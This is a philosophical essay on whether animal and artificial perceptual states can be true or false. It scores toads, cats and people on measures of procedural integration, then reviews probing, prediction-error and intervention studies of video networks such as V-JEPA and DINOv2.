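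The cat on the wall catches nothing, so the experimenter has to rely on what the cat expects. In a comment on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a reader proposes that someone who takes a cow for a horse is wrong if they confidently expect to see a horse when the light comes on. Similarly, suppose the cat sees the rabbit as fleeing, when it is actually running for its burrow and hasn't noticed the dog. The cat should then expect the rabbit to swerve when the dog cuts across its path, and may look where a fleeing rabbit would go. If it does, it will be looking in the wrong place when the rabbit runs straight on. A cat that sees only two animals running should keep its eyes on the rabbit's actual path.

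## Measuring how many skills draw on the state

Procedural integration is the number and variety of skills that can produce, use, combine and correct a state. A cat that expects the rabbit to swerve is using its view of the chase, even if it never leaves the wall. It might also use that view to keep off the lawn, or to look for the rabbit under the hedge an hour later. A toad's perception of prey seems to have little procedural integration, while a person's view of a chase has a great deal. Philosophers disagree about whether procedural integration affects how far a state can be right or wrong, or only what else the creature can do with it.

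### Six things to count

A judge can check procedural integration by asking six questions about a state:

1. How many cues can produce it? Hide the dog and see whether its barking has the same effect on the cat.
2. How many actions can it guide? Give the cat a ledge to jump to or a gap to slip through, and see whether the state guides both movements.
3. Does it serve different goals? Show the same scene to the cat when it is hungry and when it is frightened.
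4. Does it outlast the stimulus? Screen off the lawn and see whether the cat still acts on what it saw.
5. Do its parts recombine? Swap the roles of chaser and chased, and see whether the cat treats the new scene as a different arrangement of the same parts.
6. Can other skills correct it? Let smell or touch conflict with sight, and see whether the cat changes what it does.

The answers depend on what counts as one skill. A toad turns towards a worm and then snaps at it, which could count as one action or two. A workable rule is to count two actions if either can occur without the other while the state stays the same. By this rule turning and snapping are two actions, since a toad can turn without snapping, but they serve one goal. Adding the six answers together makes little sense, because a second cue isn't worth a fixed number of extra goals.

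### From one response to many

Elizabeth Anscombe observed that a grocery list can tell a shopper what to buy or record what the shopper has bought. If the list and the bag don't match, the mistake is in what was bought in the first case and in the list in the second. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) argues that the simplest representations describe and direct at once. When a hen finds food and calls, her chicks run to her. The call describes the situation, because it works only if there is food, and it directs the chicks, because its function is to bring them.

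The hen's call makes the chicks run without their having to combine a belief about food with a desire to eat. For Millikan, this makes the call more primitive than a belief or a desire. To act on a belief, an animal has to combine it with a goal, which takes a capacity for inference that chicks may lack. The call's description is still false if the hen calls over bare ground. If a chick ignores a call over real food, the description is true but the direction fails. The toad's prey state seems to be of the same type, meaning roughly "prey there" and "snap there".

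Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, objects that the idea doesn't fit the theory of content behind it. Combined with the core claims of teleosemantics, it implies that every representation describes and directs at once, so doing both no longer distinguishes the simple ones. That may be a fault in the theory of content. A call that always sends chicks running would still differ from a belief that leads to different actions on different days.

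Kim Sterelny's *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) examines why some animals developed more than simple detection systems. As Spurrett explains in *The Natural History of Desire*, these systems map a cue directly to a response, and they work well in a "transparent" environment, where an animal can directly detect whatever matters to it. Where the important facts are harder to detect, natural selection can favour states that have both robust tracking, which is sensitivity to several signs of the same thing, and response breadth, which is the capacity to prompt a range of behaviours. Sterelny calls a state decoupled when it is "relevant to many possible actions, but functionally specific to none".

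Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, quote this phrase and suggest a way to apply it. The less we can predict behavior from a state alone, the more decoupled the state is. If we know that an ant has smelled oleic acid, which dead ants give off, we can predict almost exactly what it will do, which is to carry the source out of the nest. But if we know only that Harry believes the sun is shining, we can't predict whether he will go to the beach for a tan or stay indoors to protect his skin.

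An animal can have robust tracking without much response breadth. The piping plover, a small shorebird, pretends to have a broken wing when a predator walks towards its nest, and flies off once it has lured the predator away. Plovers can learn which people are harmless, so experience changes what sets off the display. But once a plover has classed something approaching its nest as a predator, it only performs the display. Starzak and Newen therefore count the plover's state as pushmi-pullyu, despite the learning.

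Rats do better on both counts. They can learn that ordinary food in one arm of an eight-arm maze in the morning means chocolate in another arm at midday. Starzak and Newen think the rats' state has separate components for the kind of food, the place and the time, because rats quickly learn new pairings and can treat one maze as two independent sets of three arms. Starzak and Newen conclude that decoupling comes in degrees and can vary within one animal. Vervet monkeys, for example, closely tie what they register about eagles and leopards to particular escape responses, but use what they know about social relations for many purposes.

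A state can also be decoupled without outlasting the stimulus. The paper *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* uses "detached", a term from Peter Gärdenfors, for states about things that are neither present nor recently present. The cat's view of the chase would be decoupled but not detached if the cat used it in five ways during the chase and retained nothing afterwards.

When a cat watches a dog chase a rabbit, the cat's state is hard to place on this scale because the chase calls for little action from the cat. Nanay (2013), in *Between Perception and Action*, thinks that animals mostly perceive the properties they need for their own actions, as a person reaching for a cup needs its place, size and weight. But an animal may also see a thing in terms of what someone else could do with it. The cat might see the rabbit as something the dog could catch. Nanay tentatively suggests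 that this ability was a step towards representing things apart from one's own needs.

The closest evidence concerns emotion in chimpanzees. Their skin temperature fell sharply when they watched films of other chimpanzees receiving injections. It fell slightly less when they saw only the needles, although the needles then looked much bigger. Nanay suggests that the chimpanzees saw the needle as mattering to the other animal, but doesn't regard the experiment as proof. The experiment is some evidence that an ape's reaction to a scene can depend on another animal's situation, but it isn't direct evidence that a cat's can.

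### Parts that recombine

Evans's generality constraint requires thinkers to be able to exchange the parts of their thoughts. He based it on the view that a person who thinks that John is happy uses an ability to think of John and a separate understanding of what it is for anyone to be happy. If the person uses the same understanding to think that Harry is happy, no conceptual barrier should prevent them from exchanging the parts.

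Some perception seems to fail this test. Hutto discusses Ron Chrisley's example of an infant who can represent a glass in front of it and, when it hears its mother, can represent her as behind it. But the infant can't represent a glass behind it, because it doesn't yet think of objects as existing when unseen. It seems able to represent a glass, its mother, "in front" and "behind", but not every combination of them. Hutto points out that such states can still affect what a creature does.

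Susan Hurley thought that reasons for action could have similar limits. In *Animal Action in the Space of Reasons* (2003), she argued that an animal may occupy "islands of practical rationality", where it acts for reasons that it can't carry over to other situations. For example, Sarah Boysen's chimpanzees had to point to one of two piles of sweets, and the pile they pointed to went to another chimpanzee. They kept pointing to the larger pile and so kept getting the smaller one. They did much better when numerals replaced the sweets, so they could choose less to get more with symbols but not with food in view. Hurley held that an animal must be able to make mistakes to have reasons of its own, but doesn't have to be able to use every reason in every situation.

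Cussins (1992), in *Content, Embodiment and Objectivity*, tries to explain how separable parts could arise from abilities. A person who sees a mug can reach for it, follow it as it moves and notice when it changes. Cussins describes the content of the experience by these abilities rather than by the mug. The experience is still of the mug, and the abilities are how the mug is present to the person, who may not yet have the idea of an object.

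Cussins's simplest case is an imaginary sea animal that can swim forwards or backwards and registers only whether the water in front of it or behind it is warm or cold, and bubbly or clear. "In front" means nothing to the animal beyond its connection with swimming forwards, so the animal doesn't identify a place and then attribute warmth to it. He concludes that its states occur under certain conditions but have no truth-conditions. Even "wet here" and "wet not here" don't contradict each other, because nothing ensures that both concern the same bounded place.

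To show how an animal could get further, he uses a measure of its ability to find its way:

PD ratio = area from which the animal can reach its goal / area of the whole territory

"PD" stands for perspective-dependence, although a higher ratio means that the animal depends less on where it starts. Suppose a cat wants to reach a shed in the middle of a garden 20 metres square and can recognise the shed only from within 5 metres. It can succeed from about 79 of the 400 square metres, a ratio of 0.2. If it learns to recognise a birdbath from within 5 metres, and the birdbath stands 5 metres from the shed, the two circles cover about 126 square metres and the ratio rises to 0.32. At a ratio of 1, the cat can find the shed from anywhere in the garden.

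Cussins applies the same measure to finding one's way among the features of a thing. A cat that could detect the rabbit from behind, from the side or by its rustling would have a higher ratio for the rabbit than a cat that could follow it only while it ran across open grass. To have thoughts that meet Evans's constraint, a creature must have a high ratio and also be able to treat a whole network of abilities as one unit, which Cussins calls stabilisation. People often do this by giving the network a name. But a person may know very well how to get into a contorted position and recognise others in it, yet have no word for it.

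### Carrying information, being usable and being used

A researcher who records from the cat's brain may find a pattern of activity that goes with chases. That doesn't show that any of the cat's skills use it. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, separate three ideas that researchers often run together under the name "representation":

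| What the researcher means | What would support it in the cat | What it allows the researcher to say about error |
|---|---|---|
| The state carries information | Its activity varies with whether there is a chase | Nothing, since the state may equally carry information about chases and things that look like them |
| The information is usable | A simple decoder can read "chase" from the activity, and chases matter to one of the cat's tasks | The state misleads if it fails that task, but the researcher chose the task |
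| The cat uses the state | Changing the activity changes what the cat does | The state causes an action that would suit a chase when there is none |

To show that a skill draws on a state, researchers have to change the state and see whether the skill changes too. In one well-known task, a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is drifting. Many parts of its nervous system carry information about the direction, and researchers changed the monkey's decisions by disturbing one particular visual area. If disturbing a part made no difference to the decisions, that part would carry the information without contributing to the judgement.

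However, present use isn't the only thing that matters. Baker and colleagues mention a person who has memorised a foreign phrase without knowing what it means. The phrase does almost nothing until the person learns more of the language. Similarly, the cat may retain something about today's chase that guides nothing until it next meets the dog, so a judge who tests the cat for only ten minutes could miss that use.

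The researchers also asked visitors to their conference poster which idea of representation they had in mind when they thought about it, and which they relied on in print. Nobody said they used a more demanding idea in print, and some said they used a less demanding one. The poll was small and informal, but it is a reason to check what a paper measured before counting its result as evidence of use.

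### A toad, a cat and a person

The table scores three states on the six questions. "Unknown" means that the experiments discussed so far don't answer the question, which is different from a low score.

| | A toad's snap | The cat's view of the chase | A person's view of a chase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cues | Low: shape and direction of movement identify the prey | Low so far: movement on a screen affects looking | High: movement, the way a shape points, or someone's report |
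| Actions | Low: turning and snapping | Low so far: where the cat looks | High: clicking on the target, steering away, describing it |
| Goals | Low: food | Unknown | High: escaping in a game, answering a question |
| Outlasting the stimulus | Unknown: Ewert's moving shapes tested reactions to things in view | Unknown for a chase, some for a hidden object | High: people answer questions after a picture has gone |
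| Recombining parts | Low: no sign of it | Unknown | High: people tell a girl pushing a boy from a boy pushing a girl |
| Correction | Low: experience changes readiness to snap | Unknown for a chase | Mixed: belief changes, but the look of things may not |

The toad scores low for correction because it has no separate skill for detecting that the state is mistaken. Inhibition from a neighbouring brain region does stop it from snapping at everything that moves, but that inhibition helps to produce the state rather than correcting it afterwards. Hand-feeding and repetition also affect later snaps, though mainly by making toads less selective or less interested.

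Cats have abilities that could raise their scores. In 2006, Sylvain Fiset and François Doré let cats watch an object disappear behind one of several boxes. After a minute's wait, the cats still chose the right box more often than chance. Saho Takagi and colleagues reported in 2021 that cats seemed surprised when their owner's voice came from one place and then from another sooner than the owner could have moved there, so they had apparently kept track of an unseen person by sound. These results make it plausible that barking could update the cat's view of the chase, or that the view could last for a while. But each experiment involved only one object or person, and neither tested whether a cat remembers which animal was chasing which.

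A person's high score for recombination doesn't depend entirely on speech. Starzak and Newen describe Irene Pepperberg's parrot Alex, who could report an object's colour, shape or material separately. Alex shows that an animal can treat one object as having several properties, and one property as belonging to several objects, with far less language than a person has. But he had learned some words, so his case doesn't show what an animal could do without any training in symbols.

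Millikan thinks the greatest difference between people and other animals lies in correction. In *What's inside a thinking animal?* she points out that bees have dances for where nectar is but none for where it isn't. An animal that can't represent "not" can find its mistakes only by acting on them. A person can notice that "the dog is chasing the rabbit" conflicts with "the dog is not chasing the rabbit" before doing anything. This usually corrects a belief, but things may still look the same, as with the stick in water. Because the table is about perception, its human entry for correction is "mixed".

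### More nearly true or false

The claim that integration makes a state more nearly true or false can mean that the state becomes more fully the kind of thing that can be true or false. This reading is more interesting than the other one, that the state gets closer to the facts, which is clearly wrong because several skills can share a bad estimate.

Cussins gives a good argument for this second claim. He imagines someone who can identify a certain place only by its thick, leafy wood. If there is no wood, the person hasn't identified any place, so there is nothing for them to be wrong about. Someone who can also identify the place by its damp, brown ground can still find it and be mistaken about the wood. In the same way, a cat that could pick out the rabbit only as the thing that is fleeing couldn't be wrong about whether the rabbit was fleeing, because if the rabbit were merely running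 home, the cat wouldn't have picked it out at all. Each further way of following the rabbit makes more errors possible.

This is partly right, but the number of skills isn't what matters. The cat needs one way of picking out the rabbit whether or not it is fleeing, and simple visual tracking might be enough. A hundred skills that all relied on the rabbit's fleeing would add nothing. Cussins also doesn't think that a single scale measures how objective a state is. He says that progress sometimes requires people to break up a settled concept and rebuild it, as he had to revise his idea of a judge when he heard that a Frenchwoman in her early twenties was training to be one.

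A narrow but exact skill is a hard case for the claim. In 1977, Thomas Collett reported that toads judge the distance of prey in two ways. With both eyes they rely mainly on differences between the two images, and with one eye covered they rely on how strongly the eye has to focus. The distance that corresponds to a given focusing effort is:

distance in metres = 1 / focusing effort in dioptres

A toad needs 10 dioptres of focusing power to focus on a worm 10 centimetres away. If a lens in front of the eye raises this to 12, the corresponding distance is 8.3 centimetres, and a snap aimed there falls 1.7 centimetres short. Even if toads use the distance estimate only for catching prey, it still seems to be wrong by 1.7 centimetres. Using it to jump over puddles as well wouldn't make it more capable of being wrong.

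A state can be widely used but vague. One example is the state that makes a cat stop washing, turn its ears and lift its head. Sight, sound or a touch on the whiskers can trigger it, and it can lead to hunting or hiding. Its content may be only "something is moving there", which would be correct whether the thing moving was a dog, a rabbit or a falling leaf. This state has more uses than the toad's estimate but far fewer ways to be wrong.

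The claim is more plausible if "true" is used in the stronger sense, where a creature can deny what a state presents or draw conclusions from it. Recombination and correction bring a state closer to being true or false in that sense. But the state's content may already have been accurate or inaccurate without them, and they add to what the creature can do with it.

### Crossing a threshold

Other philosophers treat integration as a requirement for representation. Metapsychology's *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays*, a review of an earlier book by Sterelny, reports his view that an animal goes from detecting a feature to representing it when it can track the feature through different channels. The reasoning is attractive. If an ant responds only to oleic acid, we can explain its behavior by the acid without mentioning death. But if an animal responds the same way to the sight, sound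 and smell of a dog, its behavior is harder to explain without mentioning the dog, because the stimuli have little else in common.

The paper *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* describes a different threshold, which concerns the response. It calls people "chauvinists" if they accept that a state represents something only when the behaviour doesn't depend on one specific stimulus condition, and "liberals" if they accept that a state can represent the world even when it merely links such a condition to a response. The labels come from a debate that also includes Sterelny and Artiga.

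The plover shows why the choice of threshold matters. It has learned to distinguish dangerous people from harmless ones, so it can apparently use more than one fixed sign of danger, but it has only one response to danger near the nest. Its state might therefore pass a threshold based on the number of cues but would fail one based on the number of actions. Each of the vervet's alarm calls likewise prompts only one kind of escape, yet *Teleosemantics* gives each call a truth-condition. Mann and Pain defend teleosemantics on this point by arguing that a mapping between states and the world can make the states true or false if the mapping has a function, whereas a mere correlation cannot.

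A supporter of thresholds could reply that a boundary can be vague and still be real, like the one between a hill and a mountain. That answers the complaint that decoupling comes in degrees, but the toad is still a counterexample to a threshold based on breadth of response. Prisms and lenses disturb different cues, and both make the toad snap at the wrong distance. This gives us good reason to say that the toad misjudged how far away the worm was, even though its estimate serves one goal. Tracking by more than one cue is therefore a better threshold than breadth of response, because it is evidence that the state is about something distal. The earlier test for constancy already checks for such evidence.

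### Making the content more definite

On a more modest view, integration helps determine what a state presents. Starzak and Newen say that the content of the plover's state probably remains underspecified, even though describing it in terms of predators helps explain the bird's behavior. A single response is compatible with many possible contents, and further responses can rule some of them out.

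Suppose a state keeps the cat away from dogs, and this works whenever the dog is between one and four metres away. The state's content could be any distance in that range, judging from this use alone. If the same state also guides jumps that succeed only between 1.9 and 2.1 metres, "about two metres" fits both uses and most other distances no longer fit. Exact agreement between very different skills would be hard to explain if the state had nothing to do with distance.

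The vague state is a problem for the simple version of this view, because many skills use it and this hasn't made its content any more definite. Looking up, listening and getting ready to run all work well enough if something is moving nearby. Ten skills that need the same condition narrow the content no more than one does, so the judge should count skills that would fail in different circumstances from one another.

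Different skills can also suggest different contents for the same state. If jumps guided by the state succeeded at two metres but pounces succeeded only at 2.5, no single distance would fit both skills. Baker and colleagues discuss people who put on prism glasses and reach to one side of the thing they want. Their visual systems still carry good information about where it is, so the fault may lie in how the reaching system uses a state and not in the state itself. With the cat, we would likewise have to decide whether its state is wrong about distance or its pounce misuses a correct state. Testing other skills might help, since a fault that appears only in pouncing probably lies in the pounce. But testing a new skill can also make the state's content less certain.

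### Accuracy without integration

Burge would say that a state can be accurate or inaccurate without many skills using it, because perceptual constancy is enough. How many skills use the state is a further fact about the animal. A map of York that misplaces a bridge is just as wrong with one reader as with a thousand. Nanay reaches a similar conclusion about states that are closely tied to action. If a person's state presents a cup as lighter than it is, the state is incorrect and guides the lift badly, even if it has no other use. Nanay agrees with Burge that perception can be objective in one sense, but doubts that this detaches it from the perceiver's actions.

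This view explains the toad's short snap better than the others, but it works less well for a state that no skill uses. Some cells in the cat's visual system might keep a steady record of the rabbit's size as the image shrinks, even though damage has cut them off from the rest of the brain. A researcher could read a size from these cells and find that it was wrong. It would be odd to say that the cat was wrong about the rabbit, because the record could not affect what the cat did, remembered or expected. Burge attributes perception to the whole animal, so he could agree that the cells no longer perceive anything for the cat. But then at least one connection to the animal's other capacities matters.

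The map comparison is also imperfect because a map's makers settled what its symbols mean, but nobody did this for the toad's prey state. Theories of content still disagree about what that state represents. Burge may be right that it has some accuracy condition, but we can't judge whether a particular snap was a mistake without knowing which condition it is.

Burge's view and the view about definiteness are therefore more compatible with each other than either is with a scale of truth. Once a state concerns something in the world and some skill can use it, extra skills give us better grounds for saying what its error is, but they don't make it more capable of error. If the cat's view of the chase affects only where it looks, we may be able to say that the view is wrong about the rabbit's path, but it will be hard to tell whether it represents the rabbit as "fleeing" or as "likely to swerve".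 If the same view also led the cat, when hungry, to wait by the hedge where a fleeing rabbit would hide, and to leave when it heard the dog trot off in another direction, "fleeing" would be a much better description.

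## Running the tests on artificial systems

A network trained only on video and connected to the camera on the garden wall raises the same questions as the cat. Researchers can study it more closely than a cat because they can read and change any number inside it. They have tested several systems without language on hidden objects, grouping the parts of a picture, and planning moves in a game.

### Behavioural tests, probes and interventions

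A behavioural test compares what a system does in different situations. Many video networks only make predictions, so researchers measure how wrong those predictions are. The network processes the first part of a video and predicts how it will encode the next part. The researchers calculate the distance between this prediction and the encoding of what came next. They call this distance "surprise" and use it the way infant researchers use looking time, although it doesn't imply that the network feels anything.

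A probe is a simple classifier that reads a feature from a network's internal activity. Researchers record the activity of one layer while the network processes videos with known labels, such as "moving left". They train the classifier to recover the labels and then try it on new videos. If it succeeds, the layer carries information about direction, but the network may not use that information. Imagine a network in which one layer holds two numbers, one for the rabbit's distance and one for its colour, and the next layer calculates how far to pounce:

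pounce = (1 × distance) + (0 × colour)

A probe could read the colour perfectly, yet the colour makes no difference to the pounce.

A probe can also give misleading results if it is too powerful, because a complex enough classifier could compute the feature itself. Baker and colleagues note that the signals leaving the retina already contain information about what an object is, but in a form that a simple decoder can't extract. Researchers therefore keep their probes simple, and some compare them with probes trained on the raw input.

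An intervention changes the internal state directly. Researchers may remove a feature from the activity (ablation) or push it towards a chosen value (steering). In the example, changing the distance feature would alter the pounce, but changing the colour feature would not. Interventions need controls as well, because damaging almost any part of a network can worsen everything it does.

### Hidden balls, colours and distances

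In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Garrido, Ballas and colleagues tested V-JEPA, a network trained on ordinary videos without any text. In training, parts of each video were blanked out, and V-JEPA learned to predict how a slowly updated copy of its own encoder would encode the missing parts. The researchers then compared its prediction errors on pairs of videos that differed in one event, which made one of the videos physically impossible. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen in both videos, but in one of them it never comes out. V-JEPA's error was larger for the impossible video in 98 per cent of pairs from the IntPhys test set, 66 per cent from GRASP and 62 per cent from InfLevel-lab. Untrained networks of the same design did little better than the 50 per cent expected by chance.

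Hidden objects are useful for the distal test because no light from the ball reaches the camera while the ball is behind the screen. If the network's prediction still depends on the ball, it can't depend only on the current image. V-JEPA might have learned only a rule about sequences of images, such as that a round patch that slides behind another patch soon comes out on the other side. This is less plausible if the rule works in scenes unlike those the network learned from. IntPhys consists of simple computer-generated scenes, while V-JEPA learned from films of people doing things such as cooking and playing basketball.

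But the network did much worse on more complex scenes. For *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) made 1,012 videos with realistic lighting, cluttered backgrounds and cameras that sometimes move. They compared V-JEPA with V-JEPA 2, a later version trained on far more video, and with VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels instead of encodings.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
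| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| People | Not in this comparison | 96.4% |

The scores for the networks are the best of several runs with different settings, so they are more likely to be too high than too low. A later network, *Time-JEPA* (2026), learned from physical measurements over time as well as from video. It reached 57.8 per cent on GRASP, 2.2 points more than a similar network trained on video alone. This is lower than V-JEPA's 66 per cent, but the figures may not be comparable, because Garrido and colleagues chose the length of video that gave the best result for each physical property.

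In these tests, "shape constancy" means that a cube shouldn't turn into a cone, which is different from perceptual constancy. Unlike the experiments on frogs and mantises, none of these tests varied an object's size and distance separately.

There is some evidence of stability inside the networks. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, shifted the hue of videos and measured how far V-JEPA 2's internal states moved. The states moved by about 57 per cent of the typical distance between two unrelated videos at the first layer, but by only about 8 per cent at the last. This may be colour constancy, which Burge distinguishes from general filtering, but the experiment did not separate the two, since a network that had become less sensitive to all colour would give the same result. A network with colour constancy would ignore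 a change in the lighting but still register a change in the colour of an object.

Motion raises a similar difficulty. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every layer of V-JEPA 2, using films of a single rolling ball. The probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth, other probes' accuracy at distinguishing possible from impossible videos rose from about 50 per cent to between 85 and 95. But the researchers measured the ball's motion in the image, in pixels per frame. A ball rolling slowly nearby and a faster one farther off can cross the same number of pixels, so we can't tell from this result whether the network registers how the ball moves through space.

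The case for distal content in these networks is therefore weaker than the case that cats represent size. The networks' success with hidden balls is some evidence of distal content, but these studies did not test them with conflicting cues to a real property, such as a large image from a small, near object. The networks also learned from films that people had chosen to make. *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2026 talk, raises the possibility that such systems represent people's representations of the world rather than the world itself.

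### Models that answer in words

Constancy has been tested more directly, but in models that have language. In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 155 models that take in pictures and text and answer in text. They used mostly photographs and videos, with some material from classic psychology experiments. The average scores were 72 per cent for shape, 59 per cent for colour and 58 per cent for size. Some small models scored below 20 per cent, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored above 90. On average, a model with ten times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored about 12 percentage points higher, but parameter count accounted for only 28 per cent of the variation between models. The models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to the abilities of current models.

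Even a perfect score wouldn't settle the question about the cat. A model shown a photograph of a tilted plate may answer "round" because it has learned from text that plates are round. A wrong answer is just as hard to interpret, because the model may have misunderstood the question, for example by confusing how large a thing looks with how large it is. The answer is also a sentence, so it is true or false whatever the model's visual states are like.

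Sun and colleagues ask whether the models have "functional" constancy, which is real stability under physical changes, or only "correlational" constancy, which comes from having learned from many similar pictures. Researchers can't tell which from the models' scores. They would have to examine the part of the model that processes the picture before the model combines the result with text, and test that part with combinations of lighting, angle and distance that were missing from its training.

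### Grouping the patches of a dog

A vision transformer, the kind of network used in most of these studies, cuts a picture into a grid of small squares, or patches. To pick out the dog, it has to treat the patches that show the dog as belonging together. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe to judge from the states for two patches whether both showed the same object. Most pairs of patches don't, so a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6 per cent of the time. For the large version of DINOv2, a network that learned from pictures without captions or labels, the best probe was right 90.2 per cent of the time. It therefore removed 64 per cent of the errors that the constant answer would make:

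(90.2 − 72.6) / (100 − 72.6) = 0.64

MAE also learned from pictures alone, but by filling in missing pixels. Its best probe was right 76.3 per cent of the time, which removed only 14 per cent of the errors. CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, scored in between, at 82.9 per cent. A network evidently doesn't need language to group patches into objects, though how well it does so depends heavily on what its training rewards.

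Li and colleagues checked whether the probe could have succeeded just by detecting that both patches showed part of a deer. They trained another probe that first classified the object in each patch and then compared the classes. It did worse than the probe that compared the patches directly, so DINOv2's states contain information about more than the kind of object. In a picture of overlapping deer, the direct probe distinguished the animals and matched separate visible parts of the same deer. When the researchers removed the grouping information from the network's activity, the network's performance fell, which is evidence that it uses the information.

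*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) reports that this grouping is mostly local. The farther apart two patches of the same object are, the less likely the probe is to join them, whatever the object's size. A weaker part of the signal doesn't fall with distance but depends on the kind of object, so the probe joins two separate objects more readily if they are of the same kind. A network like this might fail to connect the nose and tail of a dog that filled the picture, and might partly merge two rabbits. It would have less trouble with a small dog and a rabbit some way apart.

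All these results come from still pictures. In a chase, the network would also have to track each animal as it moved. Joseph and colleagues found that probes could read the direction of individual objects from videos that contained several. In the films of a single ball, though, direction soon became readable from patches all over the picture, not only those showing the ball. An object file would link the direction to the ball, whereas information spread over the whole picture might indicate only that something is moving left. Binding errors would help to distinguish these possibilities. If two balls moved in different directions and the network sometimes predicted that each would continue along the other's path, it would have to be assigning directions to particular balls.

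### The missing test of a chase

No one appears to have published a test of a video network on displays of one shape chasing another, let alone displays in which the chaser and the chased swap roles. *Detecting Biological Locomotion in Video* (2021) illustrates a display in which a red triangle seems to chase a blue one, and suggests it as a subject for future research. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) describes networks that learned to classify an icon as animate if it changed position between the first two frames of a sequence, and as inanimate if it stayed still. A network can do this by following one icon, without relating it to any other.

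Results on other relations between objects are mixed. On GRASP, a version of V-JEPA scored 98.1 per cent for support (whether an object stays up only when something is under it), compared with 58.4 per cent for untrained networks. But V-JEPA was not reliably better than untrained networks on collisions, or on whether one solid thing can pass through another. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may have been rare in the training videos, or that a system may have to act on objects to learn how they affect each other. If watching is not enough to learn about collisions, it may not be enough to learn about pursuit either, though the cat on the wall has chased things as well as watched them.

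Displays of plain shapes might also be a poor test for present networks, which seem to rely heavily on how things look. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) compared networks with activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a brain area involved in recognising objects. For short natural videos, some video networks predicted the activity slightly better than networks for still images did. When the videos kept the motion but removed the normal appearance of things, every kind of network failed to predict the activity. The networks might still register motion without appearance, but in a different way from a monkey. A network that failed with discs and triangles might also still detect a real dog chasing a rabbit.

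The role-swap experiment proposed for cats would work for a video network too, with prediction error in place of looking time. Researchers could also train a probe to identify which of two shapes is the chaser, and use the same unrelated pairs to check that it detects a role rather than a style of movement.

### When the prediction is wrong

Hristov and colleagues tested whether a larger error for an impossible event shows that the network expected something else. They used films of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap, in which the ball either stopped at the height of the platform or fell past it.

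| | The ball stops | The ball falls past |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
| Gap | Impossible | Possible |

V-JEPA 2's average prediction error was higher whenever the ball stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. If the error measured impossibility, it would have been higher when the ball fell through the platform and when it stopped over the gap. The researchers set a single cut-off and counted every video with a higher error as impossible. This cut-off gave the right answer 80.7 per cent of the time over a gap but only 27.1 per cent with a platform, and it wrongly marked about 69 per cent of all possible videos as impossible.

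In each setting, the two films begin the same way, so the network makes the same prediction for both. With the platform in place, the prediction was on average closer to the ball falling through than to the ball stopping. The network's state may misrepresent the ball as continuing downwards when it stops, or a stop may be harder to predict whatever is under the ball. Two other results suggest that the size of the error depends on more than whether the events are physically possible. In a separate set of videos, repeating a single frame usually raised the error, although a still picture shows nothing impossible, and shifting the hue throughout the video lowered it.

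A bias towards one ending can't explain V-JEPA's score of 98 per cent on IntPhys. That test uses sets of four videos, arranged so that an ending possible in one setting is impossible in the other. A network whose prediction error was always larger for the same ending would be right only half the time. V-JEPA 2's score of 57.5 per cent on IntPhys 2 is much closer to the 50 per cent such a bias would produce.

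The prediction error can also occur away from the impossible event. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked the patches and moments in which each impossible event became visible, then compared the error there with the average over the whole prediction. One of their networks learned from videos recorded by cameras on the heads of infants and young children. Early in its training, the two measures gave different results on 43 of 150 pairs of videos (28.7 per cent), but the network was right on fewer than half the pairs by either measure, so it had not yet learned much. By the end of training, the measures agreed on about 89 per cent of pairs. Another network, trained on similar recordings, seemed to do well on tests of whether objects move along continuous paths. It scored about 80 per cent by the overall measure, but only 54 per cent when Xu and Cai counted just the error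 at the event.

We should treat a network's error as evidence about how it represents the ball only if the error occurs where the ball is. Similarly, if the cat looked longer at an impossible chase because a leaf was flickering in the corner of the screen, we wouldn't say that it had noticed anything wrong with the chase.

The network also differs from the cat in that it made no use of its errors in these tests. During training, it adjusts to prediction error by changing its connections, but the researchers had stopped the training and calculated the error themselves.

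### Changing a state to see what follows

Joseph and colleagues intervened on the layers of V-JEPA 2 where direction first becomes readable. Parts of these layers combine information from patches that are close together in space and time. When they suppressed the short-range connections in time, accuracy at telling possible from impossible videos fell from 78.3 to 51.9 per cent. Accuracy at classifying still photographs fell only from 33.7 to 30.3 per cent, so the intervention did not damage everything equally. When they suppressed short-range connections in both space and time, the probe for direction failed almost completely.

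They also tried to steer the direction. Changing the state along the one line that a single probe used had little effect and left the direction more than 80 degrees from the target. Changing the state along dozens of lines at once brought the direction to within half a degree of the target. But they measured each result with probes. They showed which connections the readable information depends on and that they could change a probe's reading, but not that V-JEPA 2 predicts a different path for the ball when its state for direction changes. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) likewise describes interventions on the physical information inside a trained VideoMAE encoder.

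Joseph and colleagues found that in V-JEPA 2, the patterns of activity that carried information about direction hardly overlapped with those that carried information about whether an event was possible, and they overlapped no more than expected by chance. This bears on procedural integration, because a network that used its state for direction to judge whether an event was possible would have one state serving two skills. In V-JEPA 2, the two abilities apparently didn't depend on a shared state, although they did depend on the same connections.

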